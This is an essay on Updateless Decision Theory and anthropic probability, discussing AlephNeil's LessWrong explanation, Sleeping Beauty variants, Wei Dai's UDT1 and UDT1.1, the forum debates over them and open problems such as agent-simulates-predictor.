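Several people on LessWrong had argued that questions like "Which intersection am I at?" have no answer apart from a decision theory and a utility function. AlephNeil disagrees in an addendum at the end of the post and argues that once the player has fixed her strategy, there is a "canonical" answer to how likely she is to be any given player-instance.

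We can find it by giving each player-instance a random number between 0 and 1 that she can see. In Sleeping Beauty, this amounts to waking her at a random time between 8 and 9 in a room with a clock. On heads, the chance that she wakes during the minute 8:17 at some point in the experiment is 1/60. On tails she wakes twice, so the chance is 119/3,600, or almost 2/60. If she sees the clock read 8:17, the probability of heads is therefore 60/179, about 0.335, and it approaches 1/3 as the clock becomes more precise.

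Tewolde and colleagues give a general formula, called generalized thirding, that agrees with this. It divides the chance of reaching a node by the expected number of visits to its information set. For a driver with p = 2/3, the first intersection has probability 1 ÷ 5/3, or 3/5. By AlephNeil's standard, Piccione and Rubinstein's driver assigned the right probabilities to her location and erred only in how she used them.

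A simpler version replaces the clock with a calendar that shows one of two symbols, α or β. One stands for Monday and the other for Tuesday, but Beauty doesn't know which is which. There are four equally likely cases:

| Meaning of α | Coin | Does Beauty wake on day α? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Heads | Yes |
| Monday | Tails | Yes |
| Tuesday | Heads | No |
| Tuesday | Tails | Yes |

If she sees α, she can rule out the third case. Heads is true in one of the three remaining cases, so its probability is 1/3.

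One reader objected that the symbol is random and independent of the coin, so seeing it should change nothing. AlephNeil replied that Beauty learns that α is one of the days she wakes. This is certain if the coin lands tails but has only a 50% chance if it lands heads, so it is evidence about the coin.

This evidence is odd, though, because seeing β would have led her to the same conclusion. Normally, someone who knows that every possible observation will move her to 1/3 should be at 1/3 already. That principle assumes that she will make exactly one of the observations, but on tails Beauty sees both symbols, on different days. A halfer (someone who answers 1/2) can reply that Beauty sees only one of them today, and that she should condition on that fact.

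AlephNeil acknowledged a rival method that gives the halfer's answer: choose a random branch on which the player acts at all, then choose one of the player-instances on it. Someone who reasons this way still gives heads a probability of 1/2 after seeing the calendar. Heads with α showing has a probability of 1/4, and so does tails with α showing, because on tails only half of the awakenings show α.

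### Radford Neal's version

Another reader noticed a resemblance to Neal's full non-indexical conditioning, calling that theory "mathematically incorrect" but "very nearly right". Neal's principle is to condition on the fact that somebody has all of one's memories and perceptions, but not on the fact that this somebody is oneself. Beauty may notice a fly crawling up the wall, and her heart will beat at some particular rate. The chance of exactly those experiences is tiny on any one day, and almost twice as large over two days as over one, so the probability of heads is very close to 1/3. Such everyday details do the job of the random number that AlephNeil had to add. If her two awakenings were exactly alike, the second would make the experiences no more likely, and Neal's method would give 1/2. Neal thinks such perfect repetition is arguably impossible.

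Neal also gives a version without memory loss. A sailor with a woman in each of two ports tosses a coin. On tails, he has a child with each woman. On heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. A child of his, who hasn't read it either, should think there is a 1/3 chance that she is his only child, because her birth was certain on tails and had an even chance on heads, the same ratio as in the calendar case. That answer is hard to dispute, but a halfer can still say that the sailor's two children are different people, only one of whom is asking the question, whereas Beauty is there on both days.

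### Scoring the answers

When pressed, AlephNeil admitted having no "absolute justification" for the recipe, but said that it solves an elegant decision problem. At each awakening, Beauty states a probability for each place she might be, and pays a penalty of −log of the probability she gave to the true one. Her aim is to keep the expected total as low as possible. If she gives h to the heads awakening and splits the rest equally between the two tails awakenings, her expected penalty is

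½ × (−log h) + ½ × 2 × (−log((1 − h)/2))

This is lowest at h = 1/3. The factor of 2 appears because she is penalized twice on tails. If her penalty were instead averaged over her awakenings, the 2 would disappear and the best answer would be 1/2.

This weakens the claim that the answer doesn't depend on a utility function, because adding up the penalties is itself a choice of utility function. One commenter made the related point that probability is useful as one half of decision-making, and that with memory loss or copying, the probabilities that lead to the right decisions "depend more on your preference than normally".

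Armstrong later built a decision theory around that thought, replacing these contested probabilities with how much Beauty's different selves care about each other. In an example from Neal's paper, Beauty can accept a bet at every awakening that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. Accepting is worth 0.5 × $4 − 0.5 × $3 = $0.50 if she cares about total winnings, but 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $3 = −$0.50 if she cares about average winnings per awakening, so two Beauties who agree on every fact about the experiment could still bet differently.

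Even when only the total matters, her bets don't reveal a single correct probability. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes a game in which she presses Left or Right each time she wakes. Left pays 3 on heads, Right pays 2 on tails, and the other presses pay nothing. Always pressing Right has an expected total of 2, compared with 1.5 for always pressing Left. A causal decision theorist who puts heads at 1/3 expects 4/3 from pressing Right and 1 from pressing Left, so she presses Right, while one who puts heads at 1/2 presses Left.

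Conitzer proves that causal theorists who answer 1/3 always follow the best plan in games like this, where the payoffs from each awakening add up and no choice affects a later awakening. The result doesn't cover the driver's problem, because her first choice determines whether she gets a second. It also doesn't carry over to evidential theorists. If the payment for Left is raised to 5, always pressing Left becomes the better plan, worth 2.5 against 2. But an evidential theorist who puts heads at 1/3 assumes that if she presses Right now, she does so on both days, so she values Right at 2/3 × 4 = 8/3 and Left at only 5/3. She prefers Right because she counts the second awakening twice, in the probability of tails and again in the payoff.

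## How the post differs from Wei Dai's own account, and how it was received

AlephNeil's player starts with a complete tree, but Wei Dai's agent has to work out for itself which parts of the world depend on its choice.

### UDT1: choosing one output

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent is a program with source code S. It receives an input X, a string of bits recording all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. Wei Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y rather than some other string. Any program that runs S on X would receive Y and continue. Another program might never run S but contain a differently written subroutine that always gives the same outputs as S. The choice of Y also determines what happens in that program, which Wei Dai calls a logical consequence.

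The physical universe is one more program, with S running somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program that is, so it carries a list of candidates, the world programs. An execution history is a record of how one of them runs. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal note, sets out a calculation that amounts to this:

EU(Y; X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

Here E is a list of histories, one for each world program, and U(E) is its utility. M, the mathematical intuition, gives the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned Y on receiving X. The sum runs over every possible E, and the agent returns the Y with the highest total.

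Wei Dai writes Counterfactual Mugging as a program that takes the coin toss as its argument and starts the agent with $100. On heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and deducts $100 if S pays. On tails, it runs Omega_Predict on the code of S and the input "heads", and adds $10,000 if the function returns "pay". The agent has to examine Omega_Predict and estimate how closely it follows S. Let a be the probability that the function returns "pay" if S pays, and b the probability that it returns "pay" if S refuses.

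Pay: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000a)

Refuse: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000b)

Paying is better whenever a exceeds b by more than 0.01. For a perfect predictor, a = 1 and b = 0, so paying is better by $4,950.

Wei Dai's U applies to the whole list of histories, which makes it more general than AlephNeil's average. If what the agent wants in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, U can split into a probability and a utility for each program, and the calculation becomes a weighted average like AlephNeil's. But Wei Dai's formula can also represent an agent that wants at least one of two possible worlds to go well and doesn't care about a second success, which an average over branches can't do.

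### UDT1.1: choosing a whole mapping

The February 2010 correction came from a game for two copies of the same agent. One copy receives the number 1 and the other the number 2, and each must output A or B. Each copy gets $10 if the letters differ and nothing if they match. Both want to maximize the total.

Under UDT1, the first copy considers what would happen if S returned A on input 1. That depends on what S returns on input 2, which is a separate question. If the copy has no idea, each letter gives an even chance of $20, so the letters tie with an expected value of $10. The second copy faces the same tie. If both copies break ties alphabetically, both output A and they win nothing.

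A UDT1.1 agent puts its input aside unread and compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs. McAllister's second formula is:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here f is a mapping, and M now gives the probability of E if the agent implements f. The game has four mappings:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings tie, but both copies do the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so they settle on the same mapping. Each then reads its number and looks up the corresponding letter.

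McAllister argued on the forum that UDT1 could win this game without any correction. Nobody had specified M, so a designer could make the first copy certain that A would lead to different letters and the second copy certain that B would. Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had picked the intuition to fit the answer. McAllister then proposed that M in this game should be certain, right about what happens, and right about what would happen if someone altered a single output. Only winning intuitions satisfy all three conditions. Nesov replied that nothing in the problem entitles the agent to be certain. I think Nesov had the stronger argument, since a suitable M can make a UDT1 agent do anything.

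LessWrong's wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a case in which a UDT1 agent can have accurate beliefs and still get less money than it could have. The agent sees how a coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other side of the coin, asks for a different amount. Let t be the probability it gives to the simulation asking for $10. The expected payoff is 10t dollars for asking for $10 and 20(1 − t) dollars for asking for $20, so the agent asks for $10 if t is above 2/3. The simulation reasons in the same way, which confirms the belief, and the agent gets $10. A UDT1.1 agent compares whole mappings from observations to actions, so it always asks for $20.

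### Where AlephNeil's version stands

In the main text of *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, the player should choose the action, or the probabilities of the actions, with the highest unconditional expected utility. This is a choice for one information state, as in UDT1. In the comments, AlephNeil restated the theory as "choose the strategy that yields the greatest expected utility". A strategy must cover every information state to give every branch a probability, so the restatement matches UDT1.1.

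AlephNeil didn't remark on the difference. It doesn't affect Newcomb's problem, Parfit's Hitchhiker, Counterfactual Mugging or the Absent-Minded Driver, which have one information state each, but the game with two copies has two. Suppose the player chooses A half the time in both. Her average total is $10, and she can't raise it by changing how often she chooses A in only one of them. A reader who applied the main text to one information state at a time could therefore settle on this strategy and miss the $20 that comparing complete strategies would reveal.

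AlephNeil's version also has no world programs and no logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a calculation will yield. AlephNeil acknowledged leaving out logical uncertainty but didn't think an explanation of UDT needed it. The arithmetic doesn't need it, because once the tree exists, the player only has to multiply and add. But marking the tails node in Counterfactual Mugging as an Omega node amounts to declaring that a = 1 and b = 0, which Wei Dai's agent needs its mathematical intuition to find out.

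Nobody had a general method for working out what would happen if S returned a given output. S is a fixed program, so it returns one particular output on a given input, and supposing that it returns any other is logically false. In classical logic, anything follows from a logical falsehood. If S in fact pays, then "if S refuses, Omega hands over a billion dollars" counts as true. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discuss two ways for an agent to reason sensibly about such suppositions, one based on graphical models and the other on a search for proofs.

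### The argument over who finds the copies

Nesov, whose thought experiment had started the discussion, initially read Wei Dai's theory as though it too began from a finished tree. He commented on AlephNeil's post that UDT doesn't search the world for copies of the agent. On this reading, the problem statement has to include their locations, and an agent would overlook an unlabelled copy even if its source code were identical.

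AlephNeil wondered whether the post had blurred a distinction between places where the problem mentions S by name and places that merely contain the same code. For example, would a UDT agent take both boxes if Omega examined a program T whose code is identical to that of S? AlephNeil suggested that mathematical intuition might reasonably include noticing that two programs have the same code. Nesov answered that someone had to settle this "manually" before UDT could begin.

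Wei Dai joined the discussion and sided with AlephNeil's reading, explaining that the S in the world programs stands for the agent's actual code, which the agent knows through a programming trick that lets a program reproduce its own text. Wei Dai never meant anyone to supply the locations of the copies. The agent should handle copies and predictions of itself implicitly, through their logical relation to it, though Wei Dai conceded that this method had unsolved problems. Nesov then withdrew the objection, writing that finding these locations was part of mathematical intuition and that "AlephNeil got that right, where I failed". AlephNeil had therefore understood this part of the theory, although the post left it out.

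Commenters then asked what people should do, since they can't read their own source code. One suggested that a person treat "I choose A" as meaning that everything with the same experiences and memories chooses A. Another objected that two people could share all their memories while one of them had a hidden defect that made him betray the other. This matters because AlephNeil wanted to draw a lesson for people, and someone using that lesson outside a puzzle has to judge for herself who is predicting her and who reasons as she does.

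### How readers responded

Readers who already knew the theory tended to like the post. One had just downloaded drawing software to write something very similar and was relieved to find part of the work done. Others got little from it. One complained that a post with that title had pages of discussion and diagrams but only one sentence saying what UDT is. Another was more confused after reading it, and a third, who knew all the background, found no new insight.

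AlephNeil replied to the first complaint that "I don't think there is very much to it." That is a fair defence of the single sentence, but readers also had to guess what the arrows in the diagrams meant. AlephNeil agreed that payoffs and descriptions of the games would have made the post much more accessible.

When another reader asked for a simpler explanation, a commenter reduced the theory to "Choose strategies, not actions." The commenter added that although nobody can decide in advance how to act in every possible situation, a person can commit to acting as if she had. She can then work out the best strategy when Omega appears, even if she has never considered the problem before.

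Someone else asked why problems like Newcomb's were worth considering. AlephNeil, who had no background in AI, answered that the strategies that succeed in them are in a sense "virtuous", because they involve being honest and meeting obligations. A critic replied that repeated games already explain how moral behaviour emerges. Repeated games explain why people keep promises to those they will meet again, but the hitchhiker never has to see the driver again, so they don't cover that case.

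### Later explanations

In June 2010, three weeks after AlephNeil's post, McAllister proposed another way to understand an agent that pays in Counterfactual Mugging. The agent could care only about doing the right act, defined as the one that maximizes a function its builder fixed in advance, and need not care about worlds where the coin landed differently. The builder chooses the function before the coin lands, so has an ordinary reason to choose it. This avoids AlephNeil's parallel universes, but a commenter pointed out that any agent could be said to care only about following its own rule.

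A list of references and resources for LessWrong readers linked to AlephNeil's post in October 2010. In November, cousin_it posted *another attempt to explain udt*, hoping to improve on earlier explanations. It explains the theory without trees. The agent gives each possible universe a fixed weight, finds all its copies facing the same decision with the same information, and picks the decision with the best weighted total. According to cousin_it, the agent can ignore universes where its copies have different information, because they add only a constant to the total.

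That last step fails in the two-copy game, where the payoff depends on what both copies do. On this point, AlephNeil's restatement in the comments was closer to UDT1.1 than cousin_it's later explanation. One of cousin_it's readers asked whether the weights were just probabilities, and offered almost exactly AlephNeil's rule as "my formulation". cousin_it asked what the weights would be probabilities of. A program sorting a list is running in every universe that contains it, so it makes little sense to ask which universe it is in.

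The wiki's editors now define the best agent as the one with the best policy, judged by its prior beliefs, where a policy is a mapping from observations to actions. AlephNeil gave the same definition in the comments, but used the word "strategy" instead of "policy". An older version of the wiki page, preserved in Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory*, introduced UDT as a way to treat the agent as part of the world. The current page starts from the conflict between planning and acting, as AlephNeil did.

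The editors add an example without a predictor. Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Suppose a theft costs her $10 and retaliating costs another $50. If Bob always steals from people who let it go, but only one time in twenty from people who retaliate, a policy of retaliating costs her $3 on average and a policy of letting it go costs $10. After a theft, though, retaliating only adds to her losses. The editors also say that UDT should assess the consequences of a choice as evidential decision theory does, whereas AlephNeil's account leaves that decision to whoever draws the trees.

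### What remains unsolved

The same wiki page describes logical uncertainty as not yet properly formalized, and its list of posts on UDT includes some from as late as 2026. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy said that UDT was "never fully mathematically formalized". She also said that infra-Bayesianism, a theory she works on for agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly, solves Newcomb's problem and Counterfactual Mugging.

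A problem from a list cousin_it posted in 2010 shows why logical uncertainty matters. In "Agent simulates predictor", the agent faces Newcomb's problem with far more computing power than Omega, so it can simulate Omega and learn the prediction before choosing. Whatever the prediction is, taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better. Omega can't simulate the agent, but it can foresee this reasoning, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent too weak to simulate Omega could have won $1 million.

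AlephNeil's rule says to take one box here, because the tree is the one for Newcomb's problem. But drawing that tree assumes that the prediction depends on the player's strategy, which was the point in dispute. Nesov argued in 2010 that this Omega was effectively a rock, because its prediction didn't depend on the agent. Wei Dai replied thirteen years later that Omega isn't a rock, because it reaches its prediction by reasoning about the agent. The fault lies in UDT1.1, which disregards what it has observed but not what it has calculated. When the boxes are glass, the player can set aside what she sees, but here the agent learns the prediction while it is still calculating which mapping is best.

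One reader suggested that the agent could choose not to simulate Omega. cousin_it replied that the existing formal versions of UDT had no concept of "stop thinking", and that the aim was a general theory that would handle this case automatically. Wei Dai thought the obvious lesson was to be "logically updateless", which would mean disregarding one's observations and also some results of one's own calculations. But the agent needs calculations to work out what its choices lead to, and Wei Dai considered it an open problem to make an agent logically updateless without causing other difficulties.

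Wei Dai said that the greater ability to predict is also a disadvantage in a bargaining game on cousin_it's list. Two players each write down a sum, and they receive what they wrote only if the total is no more than $10. Two superintelligences could presumably settle on $5 each. But a human playing against a superintelligence can demand $9, knowing that it will foresee the demand and ask for the remaining $1.

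UDT1.1 also depends on the copies wanting the same thing. Wei Dai described a harder version of the two-copy game, in which the copies still have to choose differently, but the first gets 4 and the second gets 5 in one successful outcome, and the reverse in the other. The copies now prefer different mappings, and Wei Dai saw no principled way for them to agree on one.
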